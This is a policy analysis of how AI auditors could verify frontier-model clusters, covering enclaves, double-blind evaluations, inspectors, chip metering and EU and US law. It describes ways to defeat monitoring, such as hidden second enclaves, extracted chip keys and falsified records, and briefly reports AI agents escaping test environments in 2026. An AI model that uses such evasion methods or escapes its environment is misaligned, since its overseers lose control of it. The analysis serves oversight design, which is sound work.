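Hiding the weights does not fully protect them, because an evaluator who sees enough of the model's internal signals can work them out. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies 8,192 incoming numbers by a table of weights. If the evaluator could record the numbers going in and coming out, each token would provide one equation for each row of the table, with 8,192 unknowns. After about 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, the evaluator could solve the equations and recover the whole table, apart from rounding errors.

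Limiting the number of questions would therefore achieve little if raw signals could leave, so the egress pipeline also has to restrict the content of each release. For example, the evaluator's program could analyse the activations inside the enclave and release only a two-byte score for each question. Ten thousand questions would then release 20 kilobytes. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples are seven million times larger, so the evaluator could not extract them whatever questions it asked.

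The scores could still reveal smaller secrets. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that developers may consider even the size of the weights highly sensitive, and a few bytes can convey it. Someone therefore has to check what the evaluator's program computes as well as how much it releases.

These checks are harder when the evaluator wants to explore. An attestation covers the software present at the start, but *INTCC* (2026) points out that it cannot approve in advance the queries a user sends later. If the list of queries is fixed, the operator can review them all beforehand, but the evaluator cannot follow up an unexpected result. Open-ended queries require the pipeline to check each release as it happens and keep a running total, because answers that are harmless individually can be harmful together, as with Sable's proofs. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for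 Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend giving evaluators only the access and data they need, and only for a limited time.

Tlaie Boria considers the enclave technology ready for production, but engineers still have to build and test the interface. The design offers three ways to set up the facility, each distributing trust differently, to encourage more developers to take part.

Pour Demain has run a first feasibility test on enclaves from Tinfoil, the company that published McCann-Sayles and Verma's account. The test used *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute, to examine GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. With the tool attached, the work took 33.4% longer inside the enclave than outside.

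That figure excludes the time the tool itself adds. In a more detailed set of timings, a job took 0.445 seconds in ordinary use, 1.567 seconds with the tool attached, and 2.168 seconds with the tool attached inside the enclave, nearly five times as long as in ordinary use. Most of the delay comes from the tool switching off a shortcut that lets the GPU replay a recorded sequence of instructions instead of waiting for the CPU to send each one. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the shortcut for layers that nobody is inspecting. The timings don't show whether a hostile evaluator could get past the egress controls.

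### The double-blind evaluations of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) lists the partners as the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, the benchmark developer MLCommons and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI launched in January under Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

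The partners ran two tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI used prompts from MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed before. These covered subjects including biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

Anthropic, OpenMined and the UK institute tested a similar procedure in 2024, in the trial mentioned at the start. The trial ran in under two hours (*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, 2025), but it used GPT-2, an old public model, and public biology questions, so neither side risked exposing a real secret.

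The 2026 enclave ran on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, one side starts the enclave and can switch it off but has no other special powers. Both sides check the attestation, upload their material and review each other's code. OpenMined's software, PySyft, runs the code only after both sides have approved it and sends the result to the recipients they chose.

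Approval is difficult when the code is itself a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only basic operations from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave. Software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only listed operations, and the other side reads the rest of the code.

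The pilot fell short of this. Gemini relied on proprietary operations that would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody could inspect or check against the list. Outsiders also could not reproduce the exact version of the enclave's operating system from its source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the responses either. Trask and colleagues' diagram of the method shows the evaluator receiving aggregate metrics. But in their account of the AVERI test, AVERI decrypted the outputs and its staff graded them, so the model's full replies apparently left the enclave in encrypted form.

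An operator that feared theft by the auditor would probably refuse this arrangement, because it could not read the outgoing file. Malicious test code could put pieces of the weights into the encrypted file, and the operator's main protection would be reviewing that code beforehand. The enclave could instead grade the replies and release only scores, which the operator could read before they left. This would require a reliable automatic grader, and the evaluator could not examine a strange reply.

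The technical report shows that two organisations can run such a test with real secrets, at least on a model small enough for one GPU, but it gives no test scores. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a greater obstacle than computing power. Their next step is to spread an enclave over many machines, which larger models would need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes that the secure auditing infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible.

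### Physical attacks and the chip maker's keys

Trask and colleagues write that compromising an enclave would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is less confident. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Protection from an enclave |
|---|---|
| Another customer on the same server | An extra layer on top of ordinary isolation |
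| An administrator of the server | Its main purpose, but not sufficient against targeted attacks |
| Someone with physical access to the server | Outside what manufacturers promise |
| The manufacturer or someone in its supply chain | Outside what manufacturers promise |

An operator that runs the test on its own cluster has both administrator rights and physical access, so it may not need the chip maker's help to read the data inside the enclave. In the August tests, Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified the attestation. The enclave made it much less likely that AVERI's questions would end up in training data by accident, but it would have been much weaker protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to read them.

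ANSSI reports that attackers have regularly got around enclave protections over the past ten years. Software that loads after an enclave starts may not appear in the measurement, so each layer has to check the next. As of October 2025, no cloud provider let users verify this whole chain for enclaves that protect a complete virtual machine. ANSSI advises anyone who considers their provider potentially hostile to switch to a trusted one or use dedicated hardware in a controlled physical environment.

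Gloria Z, who wrote the analysis during a fellowship at MIRI, considers these attacks a serious problem for a treaty because the inspected side has the chips in its own buildings. Gloria Z thinks a state could extract keys relatively easily by tapping the connection between a processor and its memory. The manufacturer's keys are an even harder problem because anyone who controlled them could sign a valid report for any software without having a chip. A state is also unlikely to accept a system that relies only on chip makers from a rival's country.

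An attestation also does not identify who hosts the machine (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025, *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*). An operator could therefore take one chip to a laboratory, extract its key, and sign false reports that appear to come from the cluster.

ANSSI mentions that each report includes a unique identifier for the chip, so the evaluator could accept reports only from a chip that it had inspected and sealed in a guarded room. This would make both the laboratory trick and on-site attacks harder, but people would have to visit the site.

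Gloria Z thinks that years of attacks by friendly experts could help fix many of the known weaknesses. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security circuits, so outsiders can check the designs but not the manufacturing. Tiny physical differences between chips could identify each chip, replacing the key that the manufacturer supplies. Companies already sell private AI services that run in enclaves, so they have a commercial reason to improve the enclaves, but little reason to pay for protection against states. Gloria Z still considers trust in the manufacturers' keys a problem without a settled solution. Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure evaluations in enclaves were one to four years away and might need new chips.

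Another response is to rely less on any single manufacturer, as Cankaya's auditing environment does. Enclaves can also be one layer of protection among several. According to Irregular, a security company, the research organisation RAND strongly recommends them for protecting model weights at its two highest security levels. ANSSI also considers them a useful additional defence, but not a substitute for trust in whoever controls the hardware. This suggests that an enclave could be enough for a regulator testing a company that has much to lose from cheating, but that rival states would need further protection.

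### Other models on the same cluster

Even a flawless enclave would show only how one model behaved in one test. The operator could submit a weaker model than the one it uses, or retrain the model the next day. To guard against this, the enclave could include a hash of the tested weights in its result. When the auditor later challenged the cluster's traffic, the re-execution would have to use weights with the same hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) similarly proposes putting test results in an open registry so that users can check that they are talking to a model that passed.

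Neither method reveals a model that never answers outside users. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second enclave beside the first, with a different model and no monitoring, and that neither enclave could detect the other. If every attestation were genuine but 1% of a 10,000-GPU data centre did something else, the hidden share would provide:

10,000 GPUs × 10^15 operations a second × 1% = 10^17 operations a second

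MIRI's proposed treaty has a strict threshold of 10^24 operations. The hidden chips would reach it in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) raises a related concern, that auditors may learn too little about a large cluster from one chip's trusted output. To rule out a second model, auditors have to account for the other chips, for example with memory wipes, taps on the internal links or chips that report on their own workloads.

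## On-site inspectors, self-reporting chips and other alternatives

An auditor who has to account for every chip can also send inspectors, station staff inside the company, rely on chips that report their own work, or watch the site from outside. These methods differ in which violations they catch and which secrets they expose.

| Method | What it detects best | How continuously it works | What it exposes | How soon |
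|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound gateway | False accounts of what crossed the boundary | Constantly | Amount and timing of traffic, and verdicts | Perhaps months of focused work, but nobody has built a complete one |
| Visiting inspectors | Hidden cables, extra equipment, tampering | Only during visits | Whatever the visitors see and remember | Simple visits now; a full high-security routine in late 2027 at best |
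| Resident auditors | Plans, and gaps between policy and practice | Most of the time | Internal records, messages and conversations | Limited access now; full access in early 2027 at best |
| Self-reporting chips | The total computing each chip has done | Constantly | Amount of computing, perhaps the type of work | About 5 to 8 years for wide use |
| Satellites and power meters | Large undeclared sites | Satellites now and then, meters constantly | Location, size and how busy the site is | Now, for rough estimates |

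### Visiting inspectors

Inspectors can find things that leave no trace in a cluster's records, such as a cable behind a wall panel or a rack missing from the floor plan. For the most demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues also propose that inspectors interview staff and destructively test hardware samples for tampering.

The main weakness of inspectors is that they go home. Suppose an operator hides a twenty-day training run at some point in the year, and inspectors arrive unannounced on random dates. With four visits a year, the chance that at least one falls within the run is:

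1 − (1 − 20/365)^4 ≈ 0.20

Twelve visits a year would raise the chance of arriving during the run to about 49%, and a 95% chance would take about 53 visits, or one a week. Even an inspector who arrives during the run may not recognise it, because a rack looks the same whichever model it is training. The inspector needs records to compare with the machines, and a gateway could supply those records.

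Inspectors also learn things they don't need to know. In War on the Rocks, Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. Silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything civilian. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain unrelated trade secrets. Daley places AI clusters between the two, because the building and its power supply are easy to see but the chips inside do many kinds of work. To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector might ask how the chips are connected and how busy they are. A rival could also use the answers to find the country's computing bottlenecks.

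Under the treaty Daley imagines, a joint secretariat would therefore compare narrow records with an inventory of chips and ask to visit a site only when the evidence suggested a violation.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not figures from technical experts, because each visit would reassure the inspecting side but also give it a chance to spy.

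Expertise could not settle the matter. Suppose instruments recorded 100 unexplained tremors in a year, and one was a secret test. Three inspections at randomly chosen sites would have a 3% chance of finding it, and seven would have a 7% chance. Inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites, but the negotiators would still have to weigh the damage from a missed test against the secrets that four more visits might reveal.

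The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the category that would have required intrusive inspection.

Negotiators of an AI agreement would face similar choices about visits, challenges and how long operators keep their records. The sampling formula gives the chance of catching a certain rate of cheating, but not the rate that would be tolerable. Negotiators could also restrict only the activities that they can verify without visits, as negotiators did in 1963.

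### Remote monitoring in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors have long left cameras and radiation detectors at nuclear plants, and since 1998 some of this equipment has sent its data off-site.

In a typical installation, the detectors feed a computer inside a tamper-indicating cabinet, which shows whether anyone has opened it. The computer either stores the readings for the next inspector or sends them over a secure link to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna or a regional office. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency now collects data directly from the cameras and sensors where it can, partly to improve security. Its cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems worked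 more than 99.9% of the time.

An AI auditor's receiving station could be on the operator's site. The IAEA describes a similar arrangement at the Rokkasho plant in Japan, which recovers uranium and plutonium from used nuclear fuel. More than 20 monitoring systems send readings in real time, over a dedicated network, to an inspection centre at the plant.

In 2024, the IAEA remotely collected 1,927 streams of data from 167 facilities in 32 countries. Those facilities were about 12% of the 1,388 facilities and other locations under its safeguards. The agency had cameras at 231 facilities, so at least 64 facilities with cameras sent no data remotely.

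Remote transmission saves inspectors from travelling to a plant just to collect data, and alerts the IAEA early when equipment starts to fail. Cameras and detectors can also stand in for inspectors during long operations. The agency gives the example of refuelling a reactor, which can take weeks.

The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, a modest saving for an agency whose staff now spend more than 14,000 days a year in the field. Total field days have not fallen overall as remote monitoring has spread. They dropped from 14,649 in 2021, when the IAEA monitored 148 facilities remotely, to 14,066 in 2022, but rose to 14,777 by 2024. The number of field verifications also grew over those years, from 3,042 to 3,155, so the totals can't show how many days the agency would have needed without remote data.

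Much of the remaining work involves handling physical objects. In 2023, the IAEA verified 26,000 seals and collected 600 environmental samples, which can contain traces of undeclared nuclear work. Inspectors also visit plants under construction to check that the buildings match the declared design. To look for undeclared activities, the agency relies particularly on complementary access, a right to visit places that ordinary inspections don't cover.

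Remote data can be most valuable when inspectors can't get in. It helped the IAEA keep track of nuclear material in Ukraine, where the war has restricted inspectors' access to some facilities.

But a host country can cut off the data. In February 2021, Iran began withholding recordings from the IAEA's cameras, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran*. It offered to hand them over if the parties restored the 2015 nuclear deal. In June 2022, it told the agency to dismantle cameras at its nuclear sites. Later the visits stopped too. The head of the IAEA (2026) told its board in June that the agency had ended all field verification in Iran in February. A board document from the IAEA (2026) adds that the agency had been unable to verify Iran's declared enriched uranium for nearly a year.

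A gateway would have a similar weakness, because the operator keeps the readable records just as Iran kept the recordings. The hashes already sent out would prove that the missing records existed, but the auditor could not recover their contents.

### Resident auditors and four levels of assurance

A resident auditor works inside the company with much the same access as an employee. Brundage and colleagues want auditors at the third of the four assurance levels to have the authority to examine any system or decision, interview all relevant staff, and follow internal messages about safety and security. The auditors would review major decisions, such as whether to start a training run, as the company makes them.

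A resident auditor could uncover violations that leave almost no evidence at the cluster's boundary. For example, researchers who secretly use a forbidden model inside the cluster still have to plan the work, reserve the chips and discuss the results with colleagues, and the auditor could notice any of these steps.

The auditor would also learn far more than whether the company complied. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or use monitored, company-issued devices, and that different auditors examine different parts of the business. Companies take similar precautions during mergers, when "clean teams" read confidential information but stay out of decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. These measures are better suited to a private auditor, who can be sued, than to one who works for a hostile state and can memorize secrets and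 report them back home.

The four levels combine remote and on-site methods in different ways.

| Level | Typical length | Remote and technical methods | People and places | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system through an online interface | Interviews with key staff; company statements taken largely on trust | Any deliberate concealment |
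| 2. Moderate | Months | Deeper access to main systems, sample logs, checks that the deployed model is the audited one | Interviews across departments, records of decisions | Undeclared training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years | Access to all models, constant monitoring, detailed accounts of computing use | Authority to examine anything and interview all relevant staff | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips |
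| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation | Short-notice and unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered the first level achievable immediately and expected the second to be achievable by the middle of the year. They recommended the first as a minimum for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They roughly estimated that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and a third- or fourth-level audit several million dollars a year.

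A gateway would be most useful at the third and fourth levels, where auditors need trustworthy accounts of what the chips did. At the lower levels, they mostly accept the company's word about its computing use. Unannounced inspections appear only at the fourth level, alongside the most demanding technical methods. If Brundage and colleagues are right, an auditor facing a company determined to cheat needs both better remote evidence and more intrusive visits.

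### Chips that report on their own work

A chip could count the operations it performs and report the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compares three ways to build such a meter.

The cheapest option is to use counters already built into the chips. NVIDIA's H100 tracks its operations, memory use and power, but engineers designed these counters for debugging, and software can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against an operator who wants to cheat.

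Another design scatters small security blocks across the chip. Each holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and checks a signed licence before allowing more. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would add little to an H100, which has 80 billion:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ (8 × 10^10) = 0.5%

An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each one is physically exposed on the chip's surface.

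Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, put the controls for each AI chip in a single extra processor. This "guarantee processor" sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all instructions and data passing between the chip and the outside. It is like a gateway for one chip, so a 100,000-chip cluster would need 100,000 of them, compared with a few dozen network gateways. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who breaks into it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published figures on how much the processor would slow the chip.

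The advantage of a licensed chip over a gateway is that the control travels with the chip. If an operator moved 5,000 licensed chips to a secret building, the chips would stop working when their allowance ran out. But licensing would not affect chips the operator already owned, which would remain usable for years.

An auditor also can't tell from a count of operations what they were for. A FlexHEG processor could monitor more, but it would then handle the operator's secrets, and both sides would have to trust it. The operator also has the chips in its own building, so it could physically attack them, as it could with enclaves.

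Ansari argues that these devices don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves visible signs, as in the IAEA's system. But somebody has to examine the chips to find those signs, so even self-reporting hardware would need inspectors.

Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would be widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari also warns that more companies may be producing chips by then, which would make it harder to get the meters into every advanced chip. Harack and colleagues estimate that network devices could take as little as several months of focused effort, though neither estimate has been tested.

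### Satellites and power meters

Training takes a lot of electricity. Ansari cites BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. If each chip draws one kilowatt, a cluster of 8,192 chips needs more than eight megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat that has to leave the building. Infrared images can therefore help reveal an undeclared data centre, and its power use gives a rough idea of how much computing it does.

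Neither method can show what the computers are doing. Power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms. A small cluster is also harder to spot, since a power draw of 150 kilowatts would not look unusual for a factory.

Power meters are of limited use for detecting cheating at a declared site. A 100,000-chip cluster might draw 100 megawatts, of which a thousand chips doing hidden work would use only about 1 megawatt. If the operator trained a forbidden model in place of the declared one, the total could stay the same. An auditor would need much finer readings, such as the one-second measurements that Rahman and Tajdari used, but these reveal more about the operator's work.

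Outside observation is most useful for finding out whether there is another cluster somewhere else, which a gateway can't show. It also exposes relatively little, because satellites can photograph a building without anyone entering it. Nuclear inspectors use satellite images too, and the IAEA acquired 1,768 commercial ones in 2023. But some steps towards a nuclear weapon are hard to detect from satellites alone, according to an article from Georgia Tech, so inspectors usually use the images to decide where to look more closely.

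### The visits that a gateway still needs

A remote channel still requires on-site inspection. Before a gateway's records can be trusted, people have to trace every cable that leaves the cluster, search for hidden transmitters and equipment, and install the taps. Afterward, they have to check the seals, replace broken parts and take suspicious components to a laboratory. The constant site monitoring in Cankaya's design could require a larger permanent presence than occasional inspections would. The limits on signals leaking through walls and power cables also depend on inspectors.

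The gateway can reduce how much confidential material inspectors see on a visit, and may reduce how many auditors need access to confidential records. Inspectors can check a seal or follow a fibre to its end without reading customers' requests or the company's code. Without a gateway, an inspector who wanted to know what the cluster did last month would have to examine its logs, and still couldn't be sure that the operator hadn't altered them.

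Finding an undeclared cluster still requires satellite images, chip sales records, or access to sites the operator has not listed. Brundage and colleagues also propose rewarding employees who report unaccounted computing power.

Nuclear inspectors faced this problem in Iraq, which was found in 1991 to have built a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one. In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. Countries began adopting the protocol in 1997.

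The agency's conclusions still distinguish between declared material and all material. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 countries, all of which had the Additional Protocol in force. For another 92 countries, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use. An AI auditor with evidence from gateways alone could likewise draw conclusions only about the clusters the operator had declared.

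## Who runs the channel, and under what rules

Before engineers install anything, the two sides have to negotiate who owns the gateway, who repairs it and who decides what a failed check means, because each choice gives one side some control over the other. Cankaya's design doesn't specify what an investigation should involve, which Cankaya regards as a partly political question.

### Installation, records and repairs

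The auditor supplies the taps, but they are in the operator's building, so neither side should work on them alone. Cankaya proposes that inspectors check random samples of the optical parts. A rival state may recruit inspectors as spies, so an operator could require each team to include people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

The agreement also has to name who receives the data. A company can take its regulator to court for passing hashes and verdicts to other agencies. In an agreement between rival states, nobody could verify a promise not to share this data, so an operator has to assume that the other state's intelligence services will get everything the auditor receives.

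The auditor can look back only as far as the operator keeps the readable records. Until May 2026, US federal agencies aiming for the highest level of a government logging standard had to keep full recordings of their network traffic for 72 hours. For the 100,000-chip serving cluster in the earlier examples, 72 hours of traffic would fill at most about 370 disks, costing €185,000. But that period would be far too short for an audit, since Anthropic's January break-in stayed unknown for about seven months. Keeping seven months of traffic would take up to 26,000 disks, costing about €13 million, and would leave more for a thief to steal.

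Nobody can update the taps, because their logic is fixed in the circuits, but the auditing environment needs new software when the rules change or somebody discovers a flaw. It runs only programs that both sides have signed, so an operator could keep an outdated screening program in use by refusing to sign its replacement. If the auditor could change the software without the operator's signature, it could load a program that searches for secrets. Cankaya suggests holding summits once or twice a year to update evaluations and standards, and the two sides could approve routine software changes there. Security repairs can't be left for six months until the next summit, so they need a faster procedure with a deadline for objections.

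The rules for a broken link depend on which part breaks. If only the line to the auditor fails, the tap can store its hashes and send them later. At one hash per 100 packets, the example cluster produces about 5.5 terabytes of hashes a day, so one 28-terabyte disk would hold five days' worth.

If the tap fails, nothing records the traffic. A 100-gigabit link can move a one-terabyte model out of the cluster in 80 seconds, so the outside connection has to shut off almost immediately. At the earlier estimate of $100,000 a day for 256 chips, disconnecting the whole cluster would cost about $39 million a day. A hostile auditor could therefore shut down the operator's business by sabotaging its own tap. The agreement could require spare hardware and make the auditor pay for failures of its equipment.

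### Deciding what a mismatch means

A failed check looks the same to the auditor whether the cause is cheating, a hardware error or faulty audit software. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

Repeating the check on other computers in the auditing environment can expose a fault in the first rerun, but it can't distinguish cheating from an accident in the cluster. If a chip in the cluster miscalculated during the original computation, its record will fail every rerun, just as a forged record would.

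The procedure that Cankaya wants both sides to settle in advance would raise disclosure and investigation level by level, and always end in a finding of either technical error or malice. The design does not specify the levels, but a workable procedure could have three:

1. The environment repeats the check with different hardware and software.
2. If the mismatch remains, the operator gives the environment the chip's maintenance history and other records from the same chip. A defective chip should also have spoiled some unrelated work.
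3. If that doesn't explain the mismatch, inspectors visit the site, examine the cabling and take the chip to a laboratory.

Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 records a day and one honest record in 10,000 fails by accident. This rate is an assumption, because nobody has built a complete system in which to measure it. The chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is:

1 − 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 0.26

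Over a year, the auditor can expect about 110 alarms. The next table assumes that each of the first two levels explains 90% of the alarms that reach it. Its last column uses a million checks a day, because Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of pieces of work daily.

| False alarms in a year | 3,000 checks a day | 1 million checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 110 | 36,500 |
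| After a repeat check | 11 | 3,650 |
| After fuller disclosure | 1 | 365 |

One unnecessary inspection a year is probably tolerable, but one a day would make the agreement unworkable. An auditor who wants to run more checks therefore needs a lower error rate per check as well as more computers.

The monthly total of mismatches is also evidence. With 3,000 checks a day, an honest operator in this example would average nine mismatches every 30 days. An operator who also falsified one record in 10,000 would average 18. If the agreement called for a wider investigation at 18, an honest operator would trigger one about once in 16 years, while the dishonest one would trigger one in more than half of all months. An operator who falsified only one record in 100,000 would average 9.9 mismatches and be hard to tell from an honest one. On the fleet that handles 17 billion requests a day, that rate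 would still mean 170,000 false records daily.

Each level also reveals more about the operator, which gives a hostile auditor a reason to produce false alarms. Keeping the extra records inside the auditing environment limits what the auditor can gain from them. The agreement could also cap the number of inspections per year, but an operator who knew the auditor had used them all could cheat more safely for the rest of the year.

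### Private auditors, regulators and rival states

A company that hires a private auditor can choose the auditor, write a contract and sue if the auditor leaks its secrets. Neither side expects the other to tamper with chips, so they may need only a machine that both accept and a record of what it released. The auditor's independence is a bigger worry, because the company pays the auditor.

A regulator doesn't need the company's agreement. It can fine the company for false records, which makes a single certified gateway more acceptable than it would be between states. But the company may fear that officials will use their access for other purposes. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a US think tank, who warned that the order could open the way to using such powers against companies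 in conflict with the administration. A company with that fear would want its own copy of everything the gateway sent out.

Rival states have no court to settle their disputes, and as Harack and colleagues note, each may have to be both operator and auditor. A state that demands intrusive inspections abroad will probably have to accept them at home. Cankaya designed the full system for this setting. The table matches the main parts to the three settings.

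| Part of the design | Private auditor | Company's own regulator | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway that hashes traffic | Optional | Yes, one certified model | Yes, with taps the auditor trusts |
| Active warden | No | Only if the regulator suspects hidden messages | Yes, with random numbers from both sides |
| Splitters that give both sides a copy | No | Useful to the company | Yes |
| Auditing environment | One machine that both accept | One machine under the regulator's control | At least three sets of computers |
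| Site security | The company's own | Seals and unannounced visits | Constant monitoring and limits on leaking signals |

### The European Union's evaluation power

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission a power that such a channel could support. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of full enforcement, including fines.

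The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate the risks of the most powerful models. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the model's weights, everything the company's employees can reach, and the infrastructure that hosts the model. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any ownership or staff the expert shares with the company, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months.

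The regulation does not mention training infrastructure, but its list of possible forms of access is open-ended. A cluster that trains a model and then serves it to customers is also hosting infrastructure. For a cluster used only for training, the Commission would have to argue that it needed access to evaluate the model. Both texts describe access to a particular model within a set time limit and do not provide for monitoring equipment that stays on site, so they offer a weak legal basis for a permanent gateway.

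One provision conflicts with the gateway design, which protects the operator by showing it everything that leaves the cluster. The Commission may order a company to switch off any logging that could record how the Commission uses the model, so that the company doesn't learn the test questions. A company might accept this rule because it can challenge the Commission in court, a protection that a rival state would not have.

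The Act also requires companies to document the training process, the computing used and the energy consumed. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations. A gateway could help check some of this information.

### Does the research exemption cover a training cluster?

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, lists pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) among the activities outside the Act. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that obligations for a general-purpose model begin with its pre-training run.

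The two positions are compatible if releasing a model brings it under the Act. Suppose a company trains a model in June and sells access to it in Europe in October. The training alone would not bring the company under the Act, but the sale would, and the company's duties would then extend back to June.

It is harder to tell whether the Act applies to a model that the company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls this an open question but argues that the Act does apply unless the company built and uses the model solely for scientific research and development. The European Commission's FAQ also treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for example when they are essential to a service for other people. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that they do not bind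 companies and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The break-ins of summer 2026 may test the exemption. In October, the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about the incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers thought the Act did not cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules would apply only once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

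According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, in early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings that month or in January. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was studying the replies.

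If the official's view prevails, whether the law applies will sometimes depend on whether anything crossed the boundary of a test environment, which a gateway's records could help establish. But the Commission could then do little about forbidden research that never crosses that boundary.

### The voluntary framework in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to powerful models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that the access lasts up to 30 days, before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. The order covers models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold set by the National Security Agency. It states that its section on these models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

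The public knows little about how this works in practice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had completed the framework in August but had not published it. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

The published order concerns access to models but not to the clusters that train them, so an agency could spend all 30 days testing a model without learning what else the developer had trained.

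Bills in Congress would require companies to disclose more about models they haven't released. One is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which Fist, Khan and colleagues describe in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. It would require developers to send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Officials would still need another way to check this information, because it would come from the companies themselves.

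### The political dispute over monitoring

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. A limit on that pace would require evidence from inside the companies, because much of the work would use models the public never sees.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposing a law that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. He opposed a general pause. The evaluators would resemble the resident auditors described earlier, and a gateway would give them records to compare with what staff told them.

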